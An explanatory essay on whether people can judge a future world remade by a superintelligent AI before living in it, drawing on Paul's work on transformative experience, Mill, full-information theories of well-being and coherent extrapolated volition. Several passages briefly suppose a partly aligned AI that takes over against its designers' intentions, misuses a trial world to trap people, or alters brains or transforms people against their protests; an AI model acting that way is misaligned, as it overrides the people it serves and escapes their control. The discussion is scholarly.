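# Can people know whether they want a future world before living in it? The test-run problem for superintelligent AI

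## The argument in outline

The test-run problem is how to find out whether people would want a radically different world before anyone builds it for them. It comes up in debates about superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Such an AI might be able to end ageing, disease and paid work, and might do so because somebody asked it to. People already choose futures they have never lived in when they emigrate or vote for a new constitution. But they keep much of their old life and can often turn back, whereas a superintelligent AI could change nearly everything at once.

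According to the test-run argument, people should work out at least some of what they want before they leave the matter to an AI. They could test a new world by living in it for a few years and then saying whether they like it. But the AI would have to build the trial world, and people may have no good reason to trust it with that. The argument is a reply to the simpler view that people have nothing further to work out if an AI does what they want.

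### The terms

*The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI well beyond humans in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. Because an ASI would have far greater military capacity than humans, people who came to dislike a world it had made and meant to keep would probably have no way to undo it.

Researchers use "alignment" for getting an AI's aims and behaviour to agree with what some person or group wants, but they set different standards for it. One goal in *What is it to solve the alignment problem* is to avoid a takeover by AI systems that flagrantly goes against the intentions and interests of the people who design and use them. An AI could meet that standard and still build a world its users came to regret. A much higher standard requires an AI to do what a person would want after learning all the relevant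 facts and thinking them through. Much of the disagreement about test runs comes from people assuming different standards.

A person prefers one world to another if she would rather have the first. What makes this true of her has long been disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the dispute to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices alone, without reference to states of mind. Economists have largely not followed him, and the view that preferences are states of mind now appears to dominate in economics and psychology, though philosophers still argue about it. The dispute matters for worlds that nobody has lived in. A person who has never had to choose between two such worlds has no preference between them if preferences are only patterns of actual choice, but if preferences are states of mind, she might already have one and be unable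 to say what it is.

A utility function represents a person's preferences by giving each possible world a number *u*, so that *u*(A) is greater than *u*(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. When she does not know which world she will get, the expected utility of the gamble is the sum of each world's number multiplied by its probability. Few people think that anyone actually has such a function in their head. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* lists as a hypothesis that these functions are often a useful model of human preferences for AI safety research, even though humans in some experiments do not seem particularly goal-directed.

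Endorsement on reflection is approval that would survive more information, more experience and careful thought. Someone may love a new world on the first day but reject it once she learns what keeps it running, in which case she liked it without endorsing it on reflection. A further assumption is that reflection would eventually settle on definite values. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* calls this the coherent extrapolated volition hypothesis: for a given human, there is some utility function V that the human's values would converge to with enough time and resources to reflect. The name comes from Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Most of the test-run problem is whether V exists and who could find it.

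### The claim that nothing is left to decide

Suppose people can make an ASI do what someone wants. On the simpler view, what a good future looks like is then a trivial question. That person should ask the ASI for whatever she wants, as fully as she can get it, and the well-known worries about such futures need no separate solution.

Some people worry that life would feel meaningless once no human contribution made a difference. If a person would dislike such a world, the AI has a reason not to build it. The AI might alter her brain so that she found everything meaningful, but if she objects to that too, it has to find another solution. The same reply applies to the worry that an AI told to make everyone happy would keep them in permanent artificial bliss, since she can want happiness without wanting that. It also applies to people who fear that an AI would freeze today's values, because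 they already want values to go on developing, and to people who care about animals or about other people's freedom. In each case, the bad outcome described is something the person does not want.

The view refers to utility functions for convenience, but it requires only that a person can compare two states of the world and say which is better. The remaining problem is political, because an ASI might serve somebody else. A person who cares about animals would then have good reason to make sure that her own wishes influence what it does. It is also possible that no world with an ASI would satisfy her. Defenders of the view say that in that case, thinking more about good futures would not help her either, and she could only oppose building the ASI.

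On this view, an AI has not done what a group wanted if the group is unhappy with the result. A common worry therefore looks incoherent, because people assume that an AI does what some group wants and then imagine the group unhappy with the result.

The simpler view is hard to fault as logic, but "what the group wants" can mean either what the members want when they give the instruction or what they would endorse after living with the outcome and thinking about it. An AI could give them exactly what they want in the first sense and still leave them miserable. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer points to a similar difficulty. He sets aside whether a superintelligent AI would want to follow instructions, and argues that people would also find it difficult to instruct one sensibly. To avoid the ambiguity, the simpler view has to use "want" in the second sense,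 and then somebody has to know what the group would endorse.

### The test-run reply

The reply starts from the alleged contradiction. Whether the AI will do what people want and whether people will like the resulting world are one question, as the simpler view itself implies. But until the AI has acted, people have no way to check the answer. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Nobody can tell before the event whether they would endorse, on reflection, the world that an ASI would make.
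2. The best-known test of a radically different world is to live in it for some years and then judge it.
3. People do not trust the ASI to build that world as a trial.
4. So people should work out some basics of what they want first, instead of asking the ASI to work everything out for them.

The claim that nobody can tell whether people would want a future world before they live in it is too strong if it covers every world. People can say confidently, without a trial, that they would not endorse a world of universal famine. The claim is more plausible for worlds that sound attractive when described and differ from the present in many ways at once. Even then, an obvious objection is that the AI will probably know the answer when the people do not. How well anyone can forecast a person's reaction to an unfamiliar life is partly an empirical question, and experiments on prediction bear on it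 directly.

Living in a world is only the best-known test of whether a person wants it, and the argument does not require the test to be perfect. Its weakness is that the person judging the world changes over the years spent there. Someone who approves of a world after five years may have learned what it is like, got used to it, or come to want different things because of it. The world's designer may also have arranged it to win her approval. Disputes about adaptation and manipulation would therefore bear on the second step even if the AI could build the trial in complete safety.

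The step about trust seems to conflict with the starting assumption that the ASI is aligned. An aligned ASI does what people want, so if they want a trial with a guaranteed way out, it will build one. The best defence of the step is that alignment comes in degrees. People might manage to make an ASI that does not exterminate them, or one that answers questions and then shuts down, without managing to make one they could safely put in charge of a whole society for five years. The simpler view does not address these partly aligned systems, because it assumes full alignment.

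Some invented numbers show how much trust a trial would require. A person gives the present world a 6, and thinks it equally likely that the new world would be a 10 for her or a 0. Moving there for good has an expected utility of 5, so she stays where she is. A trial that she could leave at will looks better. Half the time she finds a 10 and remains, and half the time she finds a 0 and goes home to her 6, which averages 8 (leaving out the cost of the bad years). Now add a probability *q* that the trial goes wrong and traps her in a 0. The trial beats staying put only if

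8(1 − *q*) > 6,

so *q* has to be below one in four. If a failed trial would be far worse than that, say −1,000, the condition becomes

8(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q* > 6,

and *q* has to be below about one in 500. A person can thus think that the trial would almost certainly go well and still be right to refuse it. How likely an ASI would be to misuse a trial, and whether people could still leave or undo the world afterwards, are the matters in dispute here.

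The conclusion that people should work out some basics first does not strictly follow. If nobody can tell in advance what they would endorse, thinking about it beforehand looks as hopeless as asking the AI. The argument holds only because "basics" can mean much less than a full judgement of a finished world. A person may not know whether she would like a life of endless leisure, but still know that she wants to be able to leave it, or that she does not want one man to decide for everyone. These preferences concern how people get to a future and what choices they have once they are there. They may not be enough to guide an ASI, and people who doubt that they are might delay the ASI while they look for other ways to learn what they want, or decide not to build it.

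### What "nobody can tell" could mean

The claim that the question has no answer before the event can mean three things. The person may be unable to know the answer, although somebody else could. The answer may be fixed, but nobody can learn it without living through the years in question. Or there may be no answer yet. A trial would show something different in each case.

A fifty-year-old hospital nurse likes her job and dreads old age. Would she, on reflection, endorse a world in which nobody works and nobody ages?

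Suppose first that she cannot know but somebody else could. Her reflective values, the function V, already exist, and her character determines how she would take to the new life. She can't see this herself because she thinks of the night shifts she would be rid of and forgets how much she likes being needed on the ward. A trial would then measure something that was already true, and a second trial would give the same result, apart from chance. A good enough observer, human or machine, could have told her the result without a trial, though she might still want one to check whether the observer was right.

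Now suppose that the answer is fixed but there is no shortcut to it. In some long calculations, the starting numbers determine the result, yet nobody can learn it without working through the steps. The nurse's verdict might similarly depend on which friends drift away, whether her grown children keep visiting, and what she takes up in the second year, when the novelty has gone. She could learn these things only by living through them, so a trial would be irreplaceable. It would also have to be long enough. Five years could show her a good deal about life without work but much less about life without ageing, since they would not differ much from five healthy years of ordinary middle age, and the hard part might come in her third century. Simulating her life in full detail would not obviously avoid the problem either, since the simulation might itself be someone living through those years.

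On the remaining reading, the nurse does not yet have a preference to find. She has never had to form a view about a life with no work and no end, and she would form one by living it, arguing about it and changing her mind. In one trial she befriends a group of painters and after five years would not go back. In another, which starts on the same morning, she meets other people and ends up wanting the ward again, and old age with it. Neither verdict corrects the other, because either V does not exist or there are several candidates for it, and which one she reaches depends on the order of events. The trial would produce the preference it was meant to test, and its designer would have influenced the result. People who take this view say that someone's preference must be defined, by a process she accepts, before an AI can be said to satisfy it.

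It would not be easy to find out which of these is true. Suppose a thousand people like the nurse go through trials and six hundred approve. If a trait that observers could have measured beforehand separates the six hundred from the rest, the verdict was knowable in advance, at least roughly. If no trait does, the split might come from accidents in the trial worlds or from people who had no settled preference when they went in, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

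The test-run argument differs under each of the three readings. If somebody else could know the answer, defenders of the simpler view can reasonably reply that people could ask the AI. The dispute is then whether the AI would answer honestly and how anyone could check. If nothing can substitute for living through the years, only a trial can give a full answer, and its dangers matter most under this reading. If there is no answer yet, even a perfectly safe trial would not discover what people want, and the basics to work out first would be which process of living and thinking people are willing to let shape them. All three readings may apply within one life. Anyone who knows the nurse may easily foresee her boredom in the first year, while her attitude to a three-hundredth birthday may not exist yet.

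## The case that a world must be lived in to be judged

The first two steps of the test-run argument resemble claims philosophers have defended about smaller things, such as tastes, pleasures and the decision to have a child.

### Judges who know both sides

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they morally ought to prefer it. If they disagree, the majority decides. People who know only one of the pleasures can't judge, because they have nothing to compare it with. By the same test, only people who had lived both in our world and in one without work or ageing could judge between them, and no such people exist.

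For Mill, a competent judge must have experienced both things and still be able to enjoy both when she compares them. He noticed that people who care for higher things when young often sink into idleness later, but he did not take this as evidence that idleness is better, because he thought they had lost the capacity for higher pleasures. Somebody who has spent five years in a new world may remember her old life well but no longer be able to enjoy it.

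Mill's test also lets everyone else rely on the judges. If the test is sound, somebody has to live in a new world before people can judge it, but most people could wait for the judges' report instead of living there themselves. To show that each person has to live in the world herself, one would have to explain what a report leaves out.

### What a report leaves out

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every fact of physics and brain science from books and a black-and-white television. When she walks out and sees something red, she seems to learn something new, which is what seeing red is like. David Lewis made a similar point about Vegemite, a salty Australian spread he had never tasted. He thought no lesson, however thorough, could teach him the taste. Hearing that Vegemite resembles Marmite would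 help only if he had already tasted Marmite.

Philosophers disagree about whether Mary gains a new fact, a new ability or a new way of grasping an old fact. L. A. Paul (2015) takes no side in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*. For her purposes it is enough that Mary could not have got whatever she gains while still inside the room.

Knowing what red is like is different from knowing whether one would enjoy it, but Paul argues that the two are connected. Because Mary does not know how red will feel, she does not know which emotions and desires it will cause in her, so she cannot tell whether to expect delight or terror. Even if somebody assured her that it would be terror, she would not know how strong it would be. This argument requires Paul's Mary to know less than Jackson's, because someone with a finished brain science could arguably work out which beliefs and desires seeing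 red would cause. Paul sets that possibility aside because ordinary people have no such science.

### Paul's argument about choice

Paul is most interested in experiences that do two things at once. They teach what nobody could learn without them, and they may also replace a person's core preferences with very different ones. Her argument about choosing such an experience runs:

1. To choose rationally, a person has to give each possible outcome at least an approximate value.
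2. If she chooses by asking what her future life would be like for her, the value of an outcome depends largely on what it is like to live it.
3. If the experience is unlike any she has had, she cannot know beforehand what it is like.
4. So she cannot give the outcome a value, and she cannot choose rationally in this way.

Her preferences also change, so when she later judges the outcome, she may no longer care about what mattered to her when she chose it.

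Paul's main example is having a first child. Prospective parents are advised to picture themselves in five or ten years and ask whether they would be happy. Paul thinks that what they picture is not evidence of how they would feel, because nothing in a childless life is close enough to having a child of one's own. A couple using this method can guess right only by luck, whether they decide for or against having children. She concludes that nobody can rationally make this decision by imagining what parenthood will be like, but she does not claim that either choice is wrong.

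More cautious decision rules do not solve the couple's problem. Under the maximin rule, for instance, a person takes the option whose worst outcome is the least bad, and she doesn't need to know any probabilities. In a doubtful restaurant, she might order the steak because she knows how bad fish can be. But she still has to rank the worst outcomes, and someone who has tasted nothing like Vegemite cannot say how bad the worst Vegemite would be.

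### The vampire's missing number

*Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of Paul's 2014 book on these choices, opens with a one-time offer to become a vampire. One painless bite would change a person permanently. She would gain new senses and immortal strength, and she would have to avoid sunlight and drink blood, though only from cows and chickens. All her friends, who used to have interests and lives like hers, have already accepted. They love being vampires, and they say that no human could understand why.

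Suppose that she gives her present life a 6. Her expected utilities then look like this:

| Option | Probability of the outcome | Value to her | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay human | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Become a vampire | 1 | ? | ? |

She has the probability, since the bite is certain to work, but she lacks a value, so the last cell stays blank too. In her talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) makes the same point about durian, a pungent Asian fruit she had never eaten. She says the utility of tasting durian is in a sense not defined for someone who has never tasted it.

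Paul objects to filling the gap with the friends' verdict, say a 10, because the friends now have the preferences of vampires. Suppose vampires rate vampire life at 10 and human life at 2, while the woman, who loves mornings and hates the thought of blood, would rate the life her friends describe at 1 and her own at 6. This gives two complete tables, which lead to opposite choices. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a way to combine the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves. His proposal bears on how much weight to give people's approval of a world they already live in.

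She may also need to know less than Paul requires. To choose using the table, she only needs to know whether the missing number is above or below 6. If she could establish that vampire life would be worth between −50 and 0 to her, she would know to refuse, even with little idea of what it was like. Paul considers decision rules that allow imprecise values but argues that prospective parents cannot reasonably narrow the range, and Paul's critics mostly propose ways to narrow it.

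### Similar experiences, witnesses and imagination

Harman (2015), in *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony*, argues that childless people can know more about what parenthood is like than Paul claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Harman thinks that caring for a much younger sibling gives a person at least some evidence, and Krishnamurthy argues that similar experiences can teach her what it is like to have a child. Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, argues that what an experience is like depends on ordinary facts that people can learn beforehand and on what the person herself is like. For example, a graduate student who has been short of money and sleep already knows what two common hardships of having a baby are like.

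Paul answers that other people's children are different in kind from one's own. If someone's past was similar enough, as Harman's may have been, Paul says that person already knew what parenthood was like, so it was not a transformative experience for them. This saves the principle, but whether an experience is transformative now depends on the person's history. A new life can't be assumed unknowable just because it is new; it has to be compared with what the person has already lived through. Some changes would probably count as unknowable on any such comparison. The encyclopedia gives the example of gaining a sense, since a person deaf from birth seems to have had no experience relevantly like hearing. It is hard to say whether a life without ageing is unknowable in the same way, since everyone has been young and that may be similar enough.

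Another objection accepts that people cannot know what a new experience is like before having it, but denies that they need to. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, imagine a "Mystery Closet" at a funfair. Entry is free, and thousands of customers have gone in and had an experience that was new to almost all of them. Every one of them says they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would be glad she went in. If the reports were evenly split, as they might be for durian, she could give herself a 50 per cent chance of enjoying the experience. She could also learn from watching people, just as anyone can see that a dog chasing gulls along a beach is having a good time.

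Paul accepted, in correspondence or conversation with Dougherty and colleagues, that Mary could rationally trust the other customers in cases this clear. In print, Paul replies that someone who relies on such reports is not choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like, and that a person making a deeply personal decision should assign the values herself if the choice is to be authentic. Paul (2019) adds that a woman who hears that motherhood will make her happier still does not know what being a mother will be like. Dougherty and colleagues answer that authenticity may require someone to aim at satisfying her own preferences, but it does not restrict how she finds out what would satisfy them.

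They have the stronger argument as far as the test-run problem is concerned. The first step of the test-run argument is about what people can know, and a choice can be well informed without being authentic in Paul's sense. If ten thousand people came back from a new world and all praised it, someone who had stayed at home would have good reason to think she would like it too.

Real witnesses are rarely unanimous. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an argument by Moss about what people can learn from mixed reports. Suppose that half of the people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who refuse an epidural, an injection for the pain, say the same. A pregnant woman who means to refuse one, or has not decided, does not know that her own chance of finding birth miraculous is 50 per cent. Moss takes this to support Paul: people facing a transformative experience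 often cannot rule out that they belong to some exceptional group, so they may not even know the probabilities. That seems right about knowledge, which is a high standard. But people can make sensible estimates without it, as insurers do for customers who may be exceptional in ways that nobody has recorded.

Witnesses can also be sincere but biased. Harman considers the objection that when parents are asked about their lives, they think of how glad they are that their children exist. According to the objection, they could reasonably be glad even if the children had made their lives worse. She concludes that it is still generally reasonable to rely on what people say about the value of their lives.

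According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kind thinks that imagining an unfamiliar life is a matter of degree. Someone who can picture an evening of babysitting can work up from there to parenthood, and people with better imaginations will get further. Arpaly also attributes the failures to poor imagination. For example, people don't think of a giraffe's coffee being cold before it reaches the stomach until somebody mentions it. Similarly, a depressed person's family may trust their own picture of depression so much that they don't believe what the person tells them. The encyclopedia responds that these views work least well for extreme changes, such as gaining a new sense, and that they allow for some experiences that people cannot imagine. If Kind and Arpaly are right, people are ignorant of unfamiliar lives in practice but not in principle, and how ignorant they are is a question for experiments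 on how well people forecast their feelings.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul thinks people facing such choices can still choose rationally. The woman with the vampire offer can't know what vampire life is like, but she can know how much she wants to discover that and who she would become. If she wants this discovery for its own sake, she has a value to put in the blank cell and can rationally accept. Bykvist (2015), reviewing Paul's book *Transformative Experience*, explains that the discovery must have this value whether the experience itself turns out good or bad.

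*Choosing to be changed*, a paper on the ethics of such decisions, tests the proposal on Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is thinking of volunteering at a hospital in wartime Syria. She might go out of curiosity about what it would be like and how it would change her. But she already has better reasons, since she values being a doctor and wants to help people in need. Those reasons would justify her decision however the experience changed her. She could also give those reasons to the people her decision affects, whereas a couple would find it awkward to tell their daughter that they had her to see what parenthood would do to them. Paul allows that people may have reasons besides discovery, so the disagreement is largely about how much discovery should matter.

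The value of discovery also gives little help in choosing between two unfamiliar lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Agnes Callard objects that Paul's proposal has no way to value one discovery above another. A superintelligent AI could offer a thousand unfamiliar worlds, and curiosity would be a reason to choose every one of them. Curiosity is also a poor reason for moving other people into a new world. Paul says it would be fine to try durian just for the heck of it, but nobody could justify changing eight billion lives on those grounds.

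### From one life to a whole world

Paul's cases are all about single lives, and in most of them other people have already had the experience. The woman offered the chance to become a vampire, for example, has friends who have accepted. But nobody has lived in a world remade by a superintelligent AI, so Mill's judges do not exist, and the choice is like a Mystery Closet with no previous customers. Moss's difficulty also gets worse, because no group has reported on such a world.

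Some people have already experienced parts of such a world, including those who have retired early, emigrated or recovered from a long illness. But their experience of the parts may not show what the whole would be like. A retired nurse knows what it is like to stop work while her daughter and most of her neighbours carry on. She can describe her free mornings, but not how they would feel if nobody anywhere needed a nurse, or if none of her friends had a working day to complain about.

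When one woman has a child, her childless friends keep roughly the preferences they had, and they can tell her that she has changed. If everyone moves into a new world at once, nobody stays outside to make the comparison. The newcomers would also make friends and have children who would not otherwise exist, so anyone asking them whether they wished the change had never happened would run into the bias that Harman discusses, on a much larger scale. In time most inhabitants would be natives, and natives know only one side, just as people today know only the other. Mill's competent judges would exist only while some people still remembered the old world and could still have enjoyed it. (In a world without ageing they might live on indefinitely, but their memories of the old world could be worth little after three centuries.)

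Permanence matters more for a world than for most experiences. Someone who dislikes Vegemite can have marmalade tomorrow, and people learn most of their tastes from small mistakes like this. If a new world cannot be undone, its inhabitants learn whether they like it only when it is too late to go back. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose work on big decisions came before Paul's, thought that people could not make them rationally by the usual standard but could still make them reasonably. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she advised softening the break with the past and keeping a way back, as a couple does by living together before they marry. This is close to recommending a test run, and it depends on people still being able to go back.

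Paul's argument is weaker in one respect when applied to a world. Its second step is that the value of an outcome depends largely on what it is like to live it. That is true of a taste, but people also judge worlds by whether they are fair, who holds power and what happens to others. Someone who would enjoy living in a city run on slave labour can condemn it without spending a day there. The second step is open to doubt even in private life. Arvan, in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), reports Campbell's view that people typically make big decisions based on their values. Arvan also reports a 2018 study by Reuter and Messerli in which what the outcomes would feel like played only a minor role.

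Paul could reply that what an experience is like may outweigh everything else, as she thinks it can in the decision to have a child. That seems doubtful for one person's own experience of a new world, unless that person is very selfish. But if they care about other people, those people's experiences matter to them too, and they know as little about those as about their own. So the second step holds for a large part of a world's value, and they can often judge the rest from outside.

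### Total ignorance or missing detail

At full strength, Paul's argument would rule out rational choice in far too many cases because, as Dougherty and colleagues point out, almost any decision might lead to some new experience. A first date could lead to parenthood, so a person who could assign no value to parenthood could not rationally accept or refuse the date. The argument would also give people no reason to avoid torture. The three philosophers have never suffered extreme torture, yet it would plainly be rational for them to refuse a couple of dollars to undergo it.

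People can therefore reject a world of constant torture without a trial, just as they can reject one of universal famine. Living there would teach them what the torture was like in every detail, and would not change their verdict. With invented numbers, and the present world again at 6, someone's knowledge of three worlds might look like this:

| World | What she can say about its value to her | Decision without a trial |
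|---|---|---|
| Constant torture for everyone | between −100 and −50 | Refuse |
| The present world without malaria | between 6.1 and 7 | Accept |
| No work and no ageing | between −20 and 10 | None yet |

She does not know exactly what it would be like to live in any of them. Her uncertainty matters only in the last row, where the range includes values above and below 6. If Paul's argument showed total ignorance, every range would be unlimited, and the first two rows are good evidence that they are not. The argument is much stronger when applied to the third row.

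Rejecting a strange world is usually easier than approving of one. One dreadful feature may be enough to reject it, but to approve of it, a person has to be fairly sure that it has no dreadful features they haven't thought of. So what people know in advance about very different worlds will mostly be which ones they don't want. They can use this knowledge to rule out a great many futures, but not to choose among those that sound attractive.

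The wide range in the third row could come from either of two kinds of ignorance that Dougherty and colleagues distinguish. She may not know which experiences she would have, for instance whether she would be painting in the third year or bored. That is ordinary uncertainty, which decision theory was invented to handle, and a good forecast could reduce it without anyone living there. Or she may know what would happen but not what it would be like, just as Mary didn't know what it was like to see red. She could learn that only by living there, but she might not need it to know whether she would approve. Paul grants that if a perfect physical duplicate of a person had a child and then told that person what values to assign, the person could use them to make a rational choice. Paul dismisses the duplicate as science fiction, so her objection is that no such witness is available.

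## The case that a superintelligent AI could know the answer in advance

A superintelligent AI might do the job of Paul's perfect duplicate. It could know a woman's history, body and habits well enough to predict whether she would approve of a world nobody had lived in, and then tell her. Defenders of the simpler view grant that people can't tell in advance for themselves, but they expect that the AI will probably know. It might find out by simulating people, which raises moral questions, or by abstract reasoning, as astronomers do when they calculate the date of an eclipse.

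Defenders add that even if the AI could not work out the answer, it would know that a person does not want to end up in some random world with no way back, because she can say so today. It would therefore leave her free to keep reflecting. They also think it makes no difference how people get such an AI. Scientists might learn to read a person's values from her brain and build them into the AI's aims, or a weaker, obedient AI might help them build a better one. In both cases, people would have an AI that does what they want.

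Critics object that this assumes most of the problem is already solved, since nobody could give an AI that aim without first learning something about what people want. That is a fair objection to a plan for building the AI, but it does not refute the claim that such an AI, if it existed, would know the answer. Experiments can test how well existing systems predict people's reactions, but defenders of the claim have a far more capable system in mind.

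### Whether the worry contradicts itself

The defenders also argue that it is incoherent to imagine someone unhappy with an AI that does what she wants. Whether they are right depends on what she wants and when she wants it.

Suppose the nurse who dreads old age asks the AI on Monday for a world without work or ageing. The AI makes it, and ten years later she hates it. A defender will say that the AI did not do what she wanted, because on Monday she also wanted to be happy with the outcome. A competent AI would have foreseen her misery and made something else.

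If "doing what she wants" means making a world she would endorse after living in it, the AI can't do what she wants and leave her unhappy with the result. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show that such a world is possible. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a person who will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and married if she doesn't. The nurse could be like this about ageing. If she stopped ageing, she would long for a life with a natural end, and if she went on ageing, she would long to stop. Even an AI that knew all this and aimed only to please her would have to leave her in one world wishing for the other.

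The AI could choose the world she would regret less, and on reflection she might agree that it had chosen well. She would then endorse the choice but dislike the world. So the charge of incoherence fails, even against people who assume a perfect AI. It is still true, more narrowly, that if some world would keep her approval, and the AI knows which one and makes it, she will not be unhappy with it.

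Later approval can't be the whole standard either. An AI that looked only at how people feel afterwards would turn Paul's reluctant human into a vampire against her protests, because she would be delighted once it was done. The AI therefore needs to know something other than what a person wants now or what she will say later. Philosophers have long suggested what she would want if she were fully informed.

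### What a fully informed self would advise

People's wishes usually seem to improve when they learn more. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, says he would stop wanting the drink in front of him if he learned that it was poison. He would stop wanting to see a certain man hanged if he learned that the man was the defence attorney and not the accused. His wish to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard would weaken if he learned that lifeguards earn even less. People can also fail to want what would be good for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and doesn't want it.

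Such cases suggest that what is good for a person is what she would want with full information. Sobel traces the idea to Mill's competent judges and lists Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among those who took it up. In Brandt's 1979 version, a person's life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the desires she would have if fully informed.

But a fully informed person has different needs from an ignorant one. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who writes as crazy88 give the example of a person who wants to see a film at the cinema and should look up when it starts. Her fully informed self would already know the time, so she wouldn't want to look it up. Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the informed self as an advisor. On his account, a person's good is what he "would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information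 about himself and his circumstances, and made no mistakes in reasoning or in choosing means to his ends.

Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, explains the formula with a person A at a particular time:

1. Give A perfect powers of reasoning and memory, all the facts and laws of nature, and knowledge of her own history, body, psychology and every path open to her from that moment. Call the result A+.
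2. Ask A+ what she would want A to want. What A+ would want for herself does not count.
3. Whatever A+ answers indicates what is good for A.

The "vivid" condition matters because A+ has to grasp what living each path would be like, as well as the facts about it. Philosophers call A+ the person's ideal advisor. An AI would only need to predict what A+ would say, not become A+.

The philosopher David Enoch doubts that anyone has a good reason to consult A+ instead of A. According to Sobel, Enoch compares consulting A+ with making sure that a watch has a charged battery. Checking the battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be no reason to check the battery. Similarly, improving A's information makes sense if her good does not depend on what she wants, but Brandt and Railton hold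 that her informed wants determine her good.

Sobel answers with the example of testing ice cream flavours. A careful tester cleans her palate between samples and changes the order, so that the toothpaste she used that morning does not spoil the first flavour. She does this to react to the ice cream as it really is, and she does not have to believe that one flavour is best apart from her reactions. This seems a good answer to Enoch, but it requires a person to get an accurate impression of each option and then compare them, which is much easier with ice cream than with whole lives.

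### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), would have an AI work out the advice. In his description, which Muehlhauser and crazy88 quote, the AI would work from the wishes people would have if they knew more, thought faster, had the characters they would like to have, and had done more of their growing up together. It would rely on these wishes where they converge and fit together, and it would extrapolate and interpret them as people wish it to. The proposal is about humankind as a whole, but Muehlhauser and crazy88 think that finding humankind's CEV may require at least partly finding each person's CEV, which they call Personal CEV.

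In an example of the basic method, a woman is about to drink a glass of bleach that she believes is water. The AI builds a model that predicts her decisions, and if the model is accurate, it predicts that she will drink. The AI then separates her values from her beliefs, replaces her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. The model now predicts that she will ask for water, so the AI brings her water.

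Beliefs are easy to separate from values in the bleach example, but much harder to separate in the nurse's case. She may keep working nights because she values being needed, or because she believes the ward would collapse without her. The AI should correct the belief if it is false, and she may then be glad to stop, but it should leave the value alone. She might not know herself which reason explains her choice, and a model could predict every shift she takes without identifying it.

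CEV would spare people from having to picture the future they are asking for. Its supporters want a procedure that accounts for what people want and what they might later regret requesting, even when no programmer can foresee the outcome. In one version, the AI extrapolates people's wishes once and acts on the result, which could be a set of goals that people would be willing to give a superintelligence. The test-run argument recommends that people work out the basics first, but if CEV worked, they would only need to work out how to extrapolate a person's wishes.

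### Three lives and one judge

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that consulting an informed self is unworkable, fifteen years before he defended the reason for doing it. According to Muehlhauser and crazy88, his main objections rest on two claims. The first is that some lives can be evaluated only by someone who experiences them, and the second is that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. An advisor who has to experience several lives can either remember the earlier ones while living the later ones or forget them.

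Suppose the nurse's ideal advisor has to rank three lives:

- **Ward:** she works as a nurse, grows old and dies at eighty-five.
- **Leisure:** nobody works or ages, and she lives for centuries.
- **Village:** she farms in a remote valley, follows a strict religion and never hears of any other way of life.

If the advisor remembers the earlier lives, the order affects what she finds. Here are invented scores for two of the six possible orders:

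| Order in which she lives them | Ward | Leisure | Village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, Leisure, Village | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Village, Ward, Leisure | 6 | 4 | 8 |

Leisure ranks highest in the first row and lowest in the second. In the first row, it comes as a relief after forty years of night shifts, and the village is then dreadful because she watches children die of infections she knows how to treat. In the second row, she lives in the village first and is content, knowing nothing else. Her later work on the ward is partly bitter because she remembers the children it could have saved, and leisure after that seems useless and selfish.

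Besides distorting the advisor's scores, memories of one life can make another impossible to live. Village is partly a life of not knowing about anything else, so an advisor who remembers the ward can't live it. Campbell makes a similar point about the murder of President Kennedy. If 1963 occurs in every life the advisor tries, only the first news of the murder can shock her as it shocked other people. Reliving a life would not help, since she would know how it ended. Whatever order she tries the lives in, only the first is free of memories of the others. Three advisors could each start with a different life, but none would have an unspoiled view of all three.

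Sobel therefore considers an advisor who forgets. She lives Ward, undergoes a procedure that removes her memories, lives Leisure, loses those memories too and lives Village. Then all the memories return and she gives her ranking. Each life is now as it would really have been. But she still has to judge them from some point of view, and each of the three lives supplies a different one:

| Point of view | Best | Middle | Worst |
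|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Ward | Leisure | Village |
| Person used to leisure | Leisure | Village | Ward |
| Villager | Village | Ward | Leisure |

The nurse cares most about being useful and hates to see people die for lack of medicine. The person used to leisure likes free time and old friends, and she would rather have the valley's slow winters than a night shift. The villager puts duty first and thinks nursing at least serves others.

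When the memories return, the advisor is none of these three people, since she remembers being all of them. Sobel argues that suddenly recalling a life may be so unlike living it that she can't judge it properly. She may remember how peaceful she felt when she thought her prayers protected the harvest, but she can no longer believe they did, and may see only a frightened woman praying. The sudden return of centuries of memories might also drive her mad. We could define the advisor as someone who stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the nurse to speak for her would go mad, in which case no suitable advisor exists.

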